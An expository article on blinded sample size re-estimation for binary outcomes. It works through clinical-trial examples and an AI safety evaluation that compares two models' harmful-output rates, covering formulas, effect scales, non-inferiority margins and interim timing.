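# Re-estimating the sample size of a trial or AI evaluation when the assumed failure rate was wrong

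## Why a wrong baseline rate spoils a sample size

Sample size re-estimation corrects the size of a study while it is still running. It comes from clinical trials, but the arithmetic fits any comparison of two groups on a yes-or-no outcome, such as an infection in a patient or a harmful answer from a language model. Before the study begins, planners have to decide how many observations to collect. The right number depends heavily on how often the outcome occurs, which they usually have to guess. If the guess is badly off, the study will be far too small to answer its question or larger than necessary.

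### Choices and guesses

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new AI model produces harmful output less often than the old one. Testers draw two random samples of adversarial prompts (prompts written to provoke harmful output) and give one sample to each model. A judge, either a person or a third model, marks each answer as harmful or harmless. Each model is an *arm* of the study, like the treatment or control group in a trial. The *event* is the outcome the study counts, and an event that is a harmful output is also called a *failure*. The *baseline rate* is the event rate in the old model or the control group. The *pooled rate* is all events divided by all observations, across both arms.

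Two equally safe models would rarely produce the same number of failures in a few hundred prompts, so the testers need a rule for telling a real difference from luck. The rule's *false-positive rate*, also called the type I error rate or alpha, is the probability of declaring a difference when there is none. Testers usually set it at 5%, and call it "two-sided" if a difference in either direction counts. *Power* is the probability of detecting a difference of the planned size when it exists, and most planners aim for 80% or 90%. For a given difference and event rate, more observations give more power.

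The planner chooses the false-positive rate, the power and (more or less) the smallest difference worth detecting. The sample size also depends on the event rate, which the planner can't choose and doesn't know. Statisticians call such a quantity a *nuisance parameter*. *blindrecalc* (Baumann, Pilz and Kieser, 2022) defines it as a parameter that affects the distribution of the test statistic but is of no interest in the test itself. In the two-model study, the nuisance parameter is the average failure rate of both models together, which affects the sample size but isn't what the study is meant to measure.

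For yes-or-no outcomes, planners usually state the nuisance parameter as either the baseline rate or the pooled rate, according to *Internal Pilot Studies*, an annotated bibliography by Szabo, Wang and colleagues (2012). Once the planned effect is fixed, each rate determines the other. If the arms are equal in size and the new model halves the failure rate, the pooled rate is three quarters of the baseline rate, so a baseline rate of 8% gives a pooled rate of 6%. The pooled rate is practical because anyone can compute it without knowing which arm an event came from.

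### The two-proportion formula

For the chi-squared test, the standard test for comparing two proportions, Baumann and colleagues give this approximate total sample size:

$$n = \frac{1+r}{r}\cdot\frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{(1+r)\,p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{r\,p_C(1-p_C)+p_E(1-p_E)}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The symbols are:

- $n$: the number of observations in both arms together.
- $r$: the allocation ratio, the size of the experimental arm (here the new model) divided by the size of the control arm. Equal arms mean $r = 1$.
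- $p_C$ and $p_E$: the event rates in the control arm and the experimental arm, if the planned difference is real.
- $p_0$: the pooled rate, $(p_C + r\,p_E)/(1+r)$. With equal arms it is the plain average of the two rates.
- $\Delta$: the planned difference, $p_E - p_C$.
- $\alpha$: the two-sided false-positive rate. At 5%, $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.5% of the time.
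- $\beta$: one minus the power. At 80% power, $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.842.

The numerator measures noise, since $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a single yes-or-no observation. The first square root is the noise if the two arms have the same failure rate, and the second is the noise if their rates differ as planned. The denominator is the square of the signal, which is the planned difference between the two rates.

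The planner guesses that the old model fails on 8% of prompts and wants the study to detect a halving to 4%. With equal arms, $p_0$ is 0.06 and $\Delta$ is −0.04. The first term in the bracket is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.06 × 0.94), or 0.658. The second is 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.96), or 0.282. Their sum is 0.940, which squares to 0.883, and dividing by $\Delta^2$, or 0.0016, gives about 552. The leading fraction is 2 when the arms are equal, so the total is about 1,104 prompts, or 552 per arm.

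### A true rate of 2%

Suppose the old model actually fails on only 2% of prompts, and the new model still halves that rate, to 1%. The relative effect is what the planner assumed, but the formula now gives about 2,320 prompts per arm, more than four times the planned 552. If the testers stop at 552 anyway, their power is about 28%, so they would fail to detect a real halving of the failure rate nearly three times out of four.

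The same calculation for other true baselines, always with a halving as the effect, shows how fast the plan goes wrong in both directions:

| True baseline rate | Prompts needed per arm | Power with 552 per arm | Failures expected in both arms, 552 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 258 | 98% | 132 |
| 8% (as planned) | 552 | 80% | 66 |
| 4% | 1,141 | 50% | 33 |
| 2% | 2,318 | 28% | 17 |

When a small failure rate $p$ falls to a quarter of its value, the sample needed to detect the same relative effect rises about fourfold. Because $1-p$ is close to one, the variance $p(1-p)$ is roughly $p$, so it also falls to about a quarter. But the difference between 2% and 1% is a quarter of the difference between 8% and 4%, and the formula squares it, so the denominator falls to a sixteenth. Put another way, information about a relative effect comes from the events. A study of the right size would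 expect between 62 and 70 failures in every row of the table, and the study with a true rate of 2% needs far more prompts to collect them.

Errors in a mid-range baseline rate also matter when the planner fixes the ratio between the two groups' rates. Nikolakopoulos, Roes and colleagues (2014), in *Sample size calculations in pediatric clinical trials conducted in an ICU*, work through a trial of low-dose dexamethasone in infants on ventilators. The event counted is a good outcome, survival for two years without major disability. To detect a 1.3-fold improvement with 80% power, the trial needs 334 infants if half the control infants reach that outcome, but 678 if only 35% do.

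### Where the bad guesses come from

Most planners take the baseline rate from earlier studies, whose rates differ. Baumann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 13 studies comparing pancreas surgery that removes the spleen with surgery that preserves it. The share of patients with complications, pooled over both operations, ranged from 0.10 in one study to 0.62 in another, so a surgeon planning a new study could justify almost any rate in that range.

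Planners sometimes have little earlier data on which to base the assumed rate. According to PANDA's *Sample Size Re-estimation (SSR)*, a page in an online guide to adaptive trials hosted by the University of Sheffield, the uncertainty is worst when there are few data from similar patients, when assumptions rest only on the opinions of clinicians or researchers, or when the standard of care has changed since the last studies. *Comparison of nuisance parameters in pediatric versus adult randomized trials* notes that planners of trials in children sometimes take their control-group rates from trials in adults, although children and adults can respond differently.

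The largest of the reviews here suggests that planned rates tend to be too high, so the errors don't cancel out across many trials. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* (Olivier, Struß and colleagues, 2024) compared planned and observed control-group event rates in heart and circulation trials that three leading medical journals published from 2010 to 2019. Of the 321 trials with usable rates, 196 (61.1%) had a planned rate above the observed rate, and 119 had one below it. The median planned rate was 11.0% and the median observed rate was 9.0%. At a planned rate of 11%, a trial needs about 1,416 patients per arm for 80% power to detect a 28% relative reduction, which is close to the median effect these trials were designed to detect. If the true rate is 9%, it needs about 1,764 per arm, a quarter more. Without the extra patients, its power falls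 to about 71%.

Olivier and colleagues could not establish why the observed rates were lower than assumed, but they suggest three plausible reasons. Medical care improves, so a rate from ten years ago is too high for today's patients. Trials exclude the old and the very ill, who have many of the events in observational data. A high assumed rate also makes a trial look smaller and cheaper, which helps when money is short. Assumed rates that came with a justification were no more accurate than those without one, so a more careful literature search may not solve the problem, although the justifications varied a lot in quality.

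Children's cancer trials show a similar tendency. In preliminary results from *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcome in randomised trials*, the control group did better than planners had expected in 33 of 45 trials. Actual outcomes ranged from 21 percentage points worse than expected to 35 points better.

The old study and the new one can also define the event differently. Many large trials appoint a clinical events committee, a panel that rules on each possible event by standard criteria. Olivier and colleagues note that these panels often identify more events than the doctors at the trial sites report, so a rate taken from a trial without a panel may be wrong for a trial with one, even if the patients are identical. Similarly, in an AI evaluation, a judge using a broader definition of harm will record a higher failure rate for the same model.

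### How much damage the errors do

If the testers run 552 prompts on each of the two models and the true baseline is 2%, a typical result would be 11 failures for the old model and 6 for the new one. That is close to the halving the developers hoped for, but the test gives a p-value of about 0.22, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the new model being half a percentage point worse to 2.4 points better. The testers have used up their budget and can't say whether the new model is safer. There is also a real risk that someone will read "no significant difference" as "equally safe", which these data don't support.

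In medicine, a wrong sample size also affects patients. Tavernier and Giraudeau (2015) point out in *Sample Size Calculation* that people who join a trial that is too small have no assurance that they are helping to improve care, and that even a positive result from such a trial may fail to convince doctors. A trial that is too large uses up resources and exposes more people than necessary to possible harm. It can also produce a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter. In AI evaluations, the waste is mostly in generating and judging answers, and judging is cheap with an automatic judge but expensive with human experts.

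The evidence on how often wrong rates ruin a study in practice is mixed. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues could compare assumed and observed values in 28 trials from children's intensive care units. The planned power averaged 83%, but with the observed values it would have averaged 73.9%. Planned enrollment in the 22 trials with yes-or-no outcomes totaled 3,326 children and should have been 3,904. The researchers call the power figures indicative only, which seems right with so few trials.

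Tavernier and Giraudeau found that wrong assumed rates did less harm in trials with yes-or-no outcomes. They took the errors that real trials had made in their assumed rates, drew 10,000 errors from a distribution fitted to them, and computed the true power of a trial planned for 80%. No simulated trial with a yes-or-no outcome fell below 60% power, and 16% of them exceeded 90%. For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, where the nuisance parameter is the standard deviation, 23% fell below 60%. These results are a fair reason to worry less about event rates, but they don't undermine the two-model example. The simulation held the absolute difference between the arms fixed, and $p(1-p)$ changes little for rates near one half, falling only from 0.25 at a rate of 50% to 0.23 at 35%. Neither condition holds when the event is rare and the effect is relative, so a wrong rate can then reduce power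 much more.

Tavernier and Giraudeau recommend planning for 90% power, which is good protection against small errors. For the two models, this would raise the planned sample size to about 739 prompts per arm, but the power would be only about 35% if the true baseline were 2%. A separate pilot study is another option, but small pilots give imprecise estimates of how often rare events occur. If the old model's true failure rate is 2%, a pilot of 100 prompts has a 13% chance of finding no failures.

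### From Stein to Gould

The main study collects better information about the rate than any pilot, and the idea of using that information midway dates from the 1940s. Statisticians first worked on the problem for averages, where the unknown quantity is the spread of the measurements. Dantzig (1940) remarked that planners usually have only a vague notion of that spread, and he proved that no useful test with a fixed number of observations could have power independent of it. In 1945 Charles Stein got round this by taking the observations in two stages and using the first to estimate the spread and decide how many more observations to take. His final test used only the first-stage estimate of the spread, which wastes information. Wittes and Brittain (1990), in *The role of internal pilot studies*, brought the idea into clinical trials in a form that wasted less information. They treated the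 first part of the main trial as an *internal pilot*, recalculated the sample size at the end of it, and kept every patient in the final analysis as if no pilot had taken place. Their worked example still concerned averages, but they named control-group event rates among the quantities that investigators could update this way. In a 1992 paper that Szabo and colleagues summarise, A. L. Gould applied the idea to event rates in a two-arm trial with a yes-or-no outcome. He re-estimated the overall rate from the pooled data, without looking at which arm the events came from, and in his simulations the false-positive rate did not rise substantially. Trialists have been slow to adopt these methods, or at least to publish their use of them. *A Unified Framework for Robust Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation* (Xu, Li and Friede, 2026) cites a 2023 systematic review that found 27 clinical trials with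 a re-estimated sample size, nine of them blinded.

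## Choosing which effect to hold fixed

Gould's method gives the testers a single pooled rate, but the sample-size formula needs a rate for each arm, and many pairs of rates have the same average. To pick one pair, the planner has to hold the planned effect fixed and choose how to measure it. In the two-model study, the planned fall from 8% to 4% is a difference of 4 percentage points, a ratio of 0.5, or an odds ratio of 0.48. The odds of failure are failures divided by non-failures, so a rate of 8% means odds of 8 to 92, and the odds ratio is the new model's odds divided by the old model's. All three measures describe the same improvement at the planned rates, but at other rates they describe different improvements, which can require very different sample sizes.

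### Splitting the pooled rate

Splitting the pooled rate means solving two equations for two unknown rates. The pooled rate has to equal the average of the arm rates, weighted by arm size, and the gap between the arm rates has to equal the planned effect. Xu and colleagues give the solutions. In the notation of the two-proportion formula, they are:

- For a fixed difference $\Delta = p_E - p_C$:

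$$p_C = p_0 - \frac{r\,\Delta}{1+r}, \qquad p_E = p_0 + \frac{\Delta}{1+r}$$

- For a fixed ratio $R = p_E/p_C$:

$$p_C = \frac{(1+r)\,p_0}{1+rR}, \qquad p_E = R\,p_C$$

- For a fixed odds ratio $A$, with $s = (1+r)\,p_0$ and $B = 1 + rA - s(A-1)$:

$$p_C = \frac{-B+\sqrt{B^2+4(A-1)s}}{2(A-1)}, \qquad p_E = \frac{A\,p_C}{1+(A-1)\,p_C}$$

With equal arms and the planned pooled rate of 6%, all three return 8% and 4%.

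Suppose the testers pause halfway, after 552 of the planned 1,104 prompts, and count 8 failures in total. The pooled rate is 1.45%. If they hold the ratio at 0.5, the old model's rate is 1.93% and the new model's is 0.97%, and the study needs about 2,400 prompts per arm. If they hold the odds ratio at 0.48, the rates are 1.95% and 0.95%, and the study needs about 2,200 per arm. If they hold the difference at 4 points, the old model's rate is 3.45% and the new model's is −0.55%, which is impossible.

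Xu and colleagues restrict the difference formula to cases where both failure rates stay between 0 and 1. With equal arms, a 4-point difference therefore requires a pooled rate of at least 2%, the rate if the old model failed on 4% of prompts and the new one on none. The testers should allow for chance, since a true pooled rate of 2% would produce 8 or fewer failures in 552 prompts more than a fifth of the time. But if the pooled rate really is 1.45%, the old model fails on at most 2.9% of prompts, and no new model could improve on it by 4 points. A larger sample wouldn't change that, so the planner has to choose a different target.

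The ratio depends on which outcome the testers count. A fall in failures from 8% to 4% is also a rise in harmless answers from 92% to 96%, a ratio of 1.043. If the testers hold the ratio of harmless answers fixed, a pooled failure rate of 1.45% implies that the new model answers harmlessly an impossible 100.6% of the time. The odds ratio avoids both problems. It always gives rates between 0 and 1, and counting harmless answers instead of failures only inverts it. But people read it as a ratio of rates, which is roughly right only when events are rare. From a baseline of 60%, an odds ratio of 0.48 means a fall to about 42%, far less than a halving.

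### When a lower rate needs fewer observations

The choice of effect can determine whether the re-estimated sample size is larger or smaller than planned. The second column below shows the total sample sizes that Baumann and colleagues calculate for a trial with 80% power to detect a 20-point difference in response rates. At a pooled rate of 50%, that difference means 40% against 60%, which is also a ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 2.25. The other two columns apply the same formula but hold that ratio or odds ratio fixed instead.

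| Pooled rate | Total size, 20-point difference | Total size, ratio of 1.5 | Total size, odds ratio of 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 194 | 194 | 194 |
| 40% | 186 | 292 | 204 |
| 30% | 164 | 456 | 236 |
| 20% | 124 | 784 | 314 |

If the pooled rate turns out to be 20% instead of 50%, a trial designed to detect a fixed difference can shrink by a third, while one designed to detect a fixed ratio has to quadruple. The sample sizes in the difference column fall because the variance $p(1-p)$ gets smaller as the rate moves away from one half, while the gap to detect stays at 20 points. With a fixed ratio, the gap also shrinks, enough to raise the required size, as it did for the two models.

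The two-model study would have the same problem if the pooled failure rate were 3%, half of what the planner expected. To detect a 4-point difference, now 5% against 1%, the testers would need about 285 prompts per arm, roughly half the original plan. To detect a halving of the failure rate, from 4% to 2%, they would need 1,141 per arm, roughly double the plan. Someone who runs the re-estimation in software without checking which effect it holds fixed could shrink the study when it should grow.

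### What a pooled rate can't reveal

The planner assumes the effect in each of these splits, because the pooled data can only estimate the average failure rate. A pooled rate of 1.45% fits equally well if the old model fails on 1.93% of prompts and the new one on half as many, if both fail on 1.45%, or if the old model fails on 2.9% and the new one never fails. It also fits if the new model is twice as bad, failing on 1.93% of prompts while the old one fails on 0.97%.

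Suppose the testers hold the ratio at 0.5 and continue to 2,400 prompts per arm. If the new model halves the failure rate, they have the 80% power they wanted. If it prevents every failure, about 270 prompts per arm would have been enough, and they had already run 276 when they paused, so they waste money but still reach the right answer. But if the models are equally safe, the baseline is 1.45%, and detecting a halving from there would take about 3,210 prompts per arm. With 2,400, the power is about 68%, so a non-significant result is weaker evidence against a halving than the testers will probably claim.

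A design by Shih and Zhao makes it possible to recover the separate rates without looking at the labels. As Guo (2013) describes it in *Sample size re-estimation in active controlled non-inferiority clinical trials*, the design divides participants into artificial strata and randomizes them unevenly within each. If 70% of patients in one stratum and 30% in another are assigned to the new treatment, the two strata have different pooled rates whenever the treatment has an effect, and those two rates are enough to solve for the rate in each arm. Guo considers this problematic because trial staff might learn the treatment difference before the study ends. I think this objection is hard to answer, because hiding the individual labels no longer protects much once staff can work out the difference.

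### Non-inferiority margins when the rate shifts

If a new model is cheaper or more capable, its developers may only want to show that it isn't much less safe. A *non-inferiority* study tests this against a *margin*, the largest increase in the failure rate that still counts as "not worse". The testers start by assuming that the new model is worse by at least the margin, and they need enough evidence to reject that assumption. Planners usually expect both arms to have the same failure rate, so they can use the pooled rate for each arm. They still have to choose between a difference and a ratio, but they do so when they define the margin.

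Suppose the developer sets a margin of 2 percentage points, assuming the old model fails on 8% of prompts. A new model is then acceptable if it fails on up to 10%, which is a quarter more failures. If the old model actually fails on 1%, the same margin allows a rate of 3%, three times as many failures. The study also becomes easier to pass, since 80% power requires only about 390 prompts per arm instead of about 2,890. A blinded re-estimation would therefore greatly reduce the sample size, and the smaller study would support a much weaker claim.

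This happened in ISAR-SAFE, a medical trial described in *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2020). The control group had far fewer events than planned. The trial met its absolute margin comfortably, but its results were also consistent with a threefold increase in risk, and the investigators did not claim non-inferiority.

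In OVIVA, a trial of oral against intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections, the failure rate was instead higher than expected. The researchers expected treatment to fail in 5% of the control group and were willing to accept 10% with oral antibiotics. The pooled failure rate was 12.5%. A fixed 5-point difference would have allowed 17.5% in the oral group, and a fixed doubling would have allowed 25%. The researchers followed neither rule and set the limit at 20%.

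Quartagno and colleagues propose that planners draw a *non-inferiority frontier* before the trial, a curve that gives the acceptable margin for every possible control rate. A fixed difference and a fixed ratio are two such curves. They favor a third, which holds constant the difference between the arcsines of the square roots of the two rates. That difference has no clinical meaning, but its variance barely depends on the event rate, so the required sample size barely does either. In OVIVA, this frontier would have allowed a failure rate of 19.5%, very close to what the investigators chose by judgment. The table applies all three frontiers to the two models, with 80% power and a true difference of zero.

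| True baseline | 2-point difference: highest rate accepted (prompts per arm) | Ratio of 1.25: highest rate accepted (prompts per arm) | Arcsine frontier: highest rate accepted (prompts per arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (as planned) | 10% (2,890) | 10% (3,630) | 10% (3,200) |
| 2% | 4% (770) | 2.5% (15,400) | 3.1% (3,200) |
| 1% | 3% (390) | 1.25% (31,200) | 1.8% (3,200) |

The arcsine frontier is a compromise whose main advantage is statistical. At a baseline failure rate of 1%, it still allows 80% more failures, and a developer who wouldn't tolerate that increase shouldn't use it just because the sample size is convenient.

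Guo proposes scaling the margin in proportion to the observed rate. If a 10-point margin suits a cure rate of 90%, the margin becomes 7.8 points at 70%. A smaller margin requires more patients. In Guo's example, a trial with 255 patients per arm has 80% power when the remission rate is 80% and the margin is 10 points. If the true rate is 60% and the margin shrinks to 7.5 points, power falls to 42%. Guo therefore updates both the margin and the sample size from the pooled rate at the interim look, then recalculates the margin at the end from the control group alone.

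That last step matters because a worse new model raises the pooled rate, which widens the margin. Suppose the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 3%. The pooled rate is 2%, and the arcsine frontier at 2% allows a failure rate of up to 3.1%, so the new model falls within the margin despite failing three times as often. With the old model's own rate of 1%, the limit would be 1.8%.

The main objection to adapting the margin is that it changes the question. Guo notes that statisticians commonly hold that the margin must be stated in advance, not chosen after the analysis. "No more than 2 points worse" and "no more than a quarter worse" are different claims, and a study that planned to test one but reports the other has departed from its plan. I find this objection convincing against OVIVA, where the investigators picked a new margin after seeing the rate. It is much weaker against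 a frontier, because the planners write down the whole curve before the first observation and the data only determine which point on it applies. Even then, a margin that depends on the observed rate can raise the false-positive rate, so Quartagno and colleagues suggest testing at a slightly stricter significance level.

### Which effect matters to the decision

The planner should choose the effect according to what result would change the decision. If the developer cares about how many harmful answers reach users, the difference in failure rates is the natural target. In a million prompts like those in the test, a fall from 8% to 4% prevents 40,000 harmful answers, while a fall from 2% to 1% prevents 10,000. Quartagno and colleagues similarly note that a rise from 5% to 10% and a rise from 45% to 50% both mean 50 more events per thousand patients, but that many investigators would find the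 first more serious.

Holding the ratio fixed makes more sense if the developer would adopt any model that halves the failure rate, whatever the rate is. It also makes sense when the test prompts are much more hostile than ordinary use, because the absolute rates in the test are then a poor guide to what users will see. The ratio is more likely to carry over, though it may not. How the planner chose the original number can also help decide. A planner who got a 2-point margin by taking a quarter of 8% was already thinking in ratios and should hold that ratio fixed.

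Holding a ratio fixed requires very large samples when events are very rare. Detecting a halving from 0.02% to 0.01% takes about 235,000 prompts per arm, and the halving prevents only 100 harmful answers per million. A reduction that small justifies such a large study only for some harms. The planner can choose a minimum baseline rate in advance and state that below it the study will stop or will only estimate the rate, without trying to detect a halving.

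Sample size is a poor reason to choose one effect over another, even though the choice can change it considerably. Li, Quartagno and colleagues (2021), in *Choosing and changing the analysis scale in non-inferiority trials*, examine INES, a trial that compared two kinds of in vitro fertilization with insemination. The planners expected 40% of couples in the insemination group to have a single baby and would accept a rate as low as 27.5% with in vitro fertilization. The trial required 190 couples per arm with that margin stated as a difference. It would have required 133 per arm with the margin stated as a ratio of successes, and 235 with it stated as a ratio of failures.

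The choice of scale also affected the conclusion. INES based its sample size on the difference in success rates but reported its results as a ratio of success rates. One of the two kinds of in vitro fertilization had a success rate of 43%, compared with 47% for insemination. Li and colleagues found that this treatment met the criterion for non-inferiority on the ratio of success rates and the odds ratio, but not on the difference or the ratio of failure rates. The planner has to choose the scale before there are any data, because choosing it after seeing the results can determine the conclusion.

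## Carrying out a blinded re-estimation, step by step

Once the planner has chosen which effect to hold fixed, a blinded re-estimation takes one count and a few lines of arithmetic. Judging how far to rely on that count is harder. In the two-model study, the testers must use a count of 8 failures in 552 prompts to decide whether to run several thousand more.

### The procedure in order

Baumann and colleagues describe the procedure for clinical trials, and it works unchanged for comparing two AI models. In these steps, every $n$ is the total across both arms.

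1. Calculate an initial sample size, $n_{init}$, from the best guess at the event rate. The planner's 8% and 4% give 1,104 prompts. A study could in principle start without this number, but the testers need it to decide when to look.
2. Set the size of the internal pilot, $n_1$, as a fraction of $n_{init}$, such as a quarter, a half or three quarters. The testers take half, which is 552 prompts, or 276 per model.
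3. When the pilot is complete, count the events and divide by $n_1$. At the planned rates the testers would expect about 33 failures. They find 8, so the pooled rate is 1.45%.
4. Split the pooled rate into arm rates, here 1.93% and 0.97% with the halving held fixed.
5. Put those two rates into the two-proportion formula to get the recalculated size, $n_{rec}$, here about 4,800 prompts, or 2,400 per arm.
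6. Apply a floor and a cap: $n = \min(\max(n_1, n_{rec}), n_{max})$. The floor is $n_1$, because the testers can't take back prompts they have already run. The cap, $n_{max}$, is the largest study they are willing to run, and planners often set it as a multiple of $n_{init}$.
7. Collect the remaining $n_2 = n - n_1$ observations exactly as before, with the same source of prompts, the same split between the models and the same judge. Without a cap, that means about 4,250 more prompts.
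8. Reveal which answers came from which model, and run the planned test once on all $n$ observations.

The last step is to analyze the data from both stages together, as one study. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* uses the same rule in a diagnostic setting. The ordinary test remains valid, or very nearly so, because the pooled rate contains almost no information about the difference between the arms. If the new model halves a true failure rate of 2%, a typical final result with 2,400 prompts per arm is 48 failures against 24. The p-value is then about 0.004, compared with 0.22 at the original sample size.

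Testers may not want to change the sample size every time the pooled rate moves slightly. PANDA suggests a tolerance rule that keeps the original size if the revised power is close enough to the target. In the two-model study, 30 to 37 failures in the pilot would give the original plan a power between about 75% and 85%. Chance alone moves the count by about 6 in either direction, so it makes sense to keep the original size if the count is between 30 and 37.

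### Designs that may only grow

The floor of $n_1$ in step 6 lets the study end smaller than planned. *Blinded sample size re-calculation in multiple composite population designs with normal data* (2020) attributes this *unrestricted* design to Birkett and Day (1994). Wittes and Brittain had earlier proposed a *restricted* design, which raises the floor to $n_{init}$ so that the study can grow but not shrink.

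The table applies both designs to different failure counts in the 552-prompt pilot, with the halving held fixed and a cap of 1,500 prompts per arm. The intervals come from the 95% confidence interval for the pooled rate. All sizes are per arm.

| Failures in pilot | Pooled rate | Recalculated size (95% interval) | Final size, may shrink | Final size, may only grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 12.0% | 260 (200 to 340) | 276 | 552 |
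| 33 | 6.0% | 550 (390 to 810) | 550 | 550 |
| 17 | 3.1% | 1,110 (690 to 1,900) | 1,110 | 1,110 |
| 8 | 1.4% | 2,400 (1,200 to 5,600) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 6,460 (2,200 to 31,000) | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The designs differ only when failures are more common than planned. With 66 failures, the unrestricted study stops immediately and saves 552 prompts, while the restricted study runs all 1,104 and ends with about 98% power, which is more than necessary.

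PANDA quotes 2010 guidance in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against decreasing the sample size, because early estimates vary so much that investigators may choose the new size badly. The FDA's 2019 guidance, which replaced it, neither forbids nor endorses a decrease, but recommends algorithms specified in advance. PANDA describes a decrease as reasonable if the pilot is fairly large and the recalculated size is far below the planned one.

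The risk of shrinking a study depends on whether the planner holds the ratio or the difference fixed. With a fixed ratio, the recalculated size falls only when events are more common than planned, so the pilot contains plenty of them. The 66 failures in the first row are enough to estimate the pooled rate to within about 12%. With a fixed difference, the size falls as events become rarer, so the study shrinks when the pilot has the fewest events from which to estimate the rate. In Baumann and colleagues' trial with a 20-point difference, a true pooled rate of 20% calls for 124 patients. After a pilot of 62, half of the recalculated sizes fall between 108 and 138, but they range from 62 to 190, so the trial can stop at half the size it needs.

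Planners may also keep the original size as a floor because a trial needs its full sample for secondary questions, or because testers have promised separate results for each type of harm. Predictability is a weaker reason, because a floor prevents a study from finishing early and only a cap limits how long it can run. Homma's *Statistical Methods in bbssr* recommends the restricted design to planners who want certainty about the timeline, on the ground that the study won't run longer than planned, but the formula on the same page allows the final size to exceed the planned size and never to fall below it.

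### How precise is the recalculated size?

Eight failures in 552 pilot prompts are enough to show that the planned pooled rate of 6% was too high. If that rate were correct, a pilot of this size would produce 8 or fewer failures less than one time in a million. But eight failures give only a rough estimate of the right sample size, which could be anywhere from 1,200 to 5,600 prompts per arm.

The precision depends almost entirely on the number of events. If each of $N$ observations has probability $p$ of being an event, the count $X$ has mean $Np$ and variance $Np(1-p)$. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative error:

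$$\frac{\sqrt{Np(1-p)}}{Np} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

When events are rare, $1-p$ is close to one, so the relative error is roughly one over the square root of $Np$, the expected number of events. For example, 25 failures give the pooled rate a relative error of about 20%, whether they come from 400 prompts or 4,000.

The recalculated size inherits this error. When events are rare and the planner holds a halving fixed, the arm rates are $\frac{4}{3}p_0$ and $\frac{2}{3}p_0$, and the two-proportion formula reduces to

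$$n_{\text{per arm}} \approx \frac{(1.96+0.842)^2 \times 2p_0}{\left(\frac{2}{3}p_0\right)^2} \approx \frac{35}{p_0}$$

The recalculated size is inversely proportional to the pooled rate, so a 20% error in the rate causes roughly a 20% error in the size. For small counts, factors describe the error more accurately than percentages. Dividing and multiplying the recalculated size by $e^{1.96/\sqrt{X}}$, where $X$ is the number of failures, gives the ends of an approximate 95% interval. With 8 failures and a recalculated size of 2,400, the factor is 2.0 and the interval runs from 1,200 to 4,800. The exact interval extends further at the top because the distribution of small counts is skewed.

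| Failures counted | Relative error | 95% factor | Prompts needed at a pooled rate of 6% | Prompts needed at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35% | 2.0 | 133 | 533 |
| 16 | 25% | 1.6 | 267 | 1,067 |
| 25 | 20% | 1.5 | 417 | 1,667 |
| 36 | 17% | 1.4 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 14% | 1.3 | 833 | 3,333 |

The last two columns count both arms together. The testers thought half of the planned sample would be a generous pilot, and it would have been if the planned failure rate had been correct. At the true rate, it was about an eighth of the prompts they needed.

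### When to look

A look that comes too early gives an unreliable sample size, but by the time of a late look the study may have already passed the size it needed, or the hospitals may have stopped recruiting. Baumann and colleagues and PANDA both describe this trade-off and express the timing as a share of the planned sample. For rare events, it is better to base the timing on a target number of events. The planner can choose how many events the pilot should contain, perhaps 25 to 35, and divide by the lowest pooled rate that seems plausible to get the pilot's size. If that rate is 1.5%, 25 failures take about 1,670 prompts, which is more than the whole original study.

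An early look lowers average power less than you might expect from the wide interval. Suppose the true baseline is 2%, so the study needs about 2,320 prompts per arm. With no cap, power averages about 80% over all the counts that a 552-prompt pilot could produce. But that average combines studies that are far too large with studies that are too small. About one in five would end with too few prompts for even 70% power, and the average size would be about 2,700 per arm. If the testers waited until they had 1,200 prompts per arm, only about one study in seventeen would fall below 70% power, and the average size would be about 2,380 per arm.

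Simulations with measured outcomes, where the pilot estimates a spread instead of a rate, show the same instability. Xu and colleagues simulated trials that needed about 63 patients per arm. With pilots of 5, 10 and 50 patients per arm, the standard deviation of the final size was 31, 22 and 9, and the power was 75%, 78% and 80%, respectively. *Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation Accounting for Uncertainty in Mid-Trial Estimation* (Maeda, Hattori and Friede, 2026) cites two real trials with such small pilots, a pancreatitis trial that recalculated its size from 12 patients and a Parkinson's trial that did so from 22.

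Maeda and colleagues propose planning on a pessimistic estimate of the variance. They put an upper confidence limit for the variance into the sample-size formula and choose the confidence level so that the study reaches its target power. Their method covers only measured outcomes. For the two models, the equivalent would be a lower confidence limit for the pooled failure rate. With 8 failures, an 80% lower limit is about 1.0%, which raises the size from 2,400 to about 3,460 per arm. That is a large increase to make because of a small count when the testers can wait for more failures instead. The approach makes more sense in a rare-disease trial, where the investigators may get only one chance to look at the data.

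### Whether to look again

PANDA recommends re-estimating once and says a second look has no advantage if the first had enough data. The two-model pilot did not have enough, so the testers can treat 2,400 per arm as a provisional target, continue to 1,200 per arm, and count the failures again. If the true baseline is 2%, they should expect about 36 failures in the 2,400 prompts across both arms. Exactly 36 would give a pooled rate of 1.5% and a new size of about 2,320 per arm (95% interval 1,700 to 3,300), which is close to the provisional target but much better supported.

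Repeated looks mostly make the final sample size less variable. *Blinded continuous information monitoring of recurrent event endpoints with time trends* (Mütze, Salem and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work by Friede and Miller, which found that designs with several blinded looks have about the same power and expected size as designs with one. At the extreme, investigators re-estimate after every new observation and stop when the data are precise enough. *Event‐Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials With Recurrent Events* simulates a version with daily checks that begin six months into the trial. If failures are rare and the assumed effect stays fixed at a halving of the failure rate, constant re-estimation amounts to stopping at about 70 failures in total, whatever the rate turns out to be.

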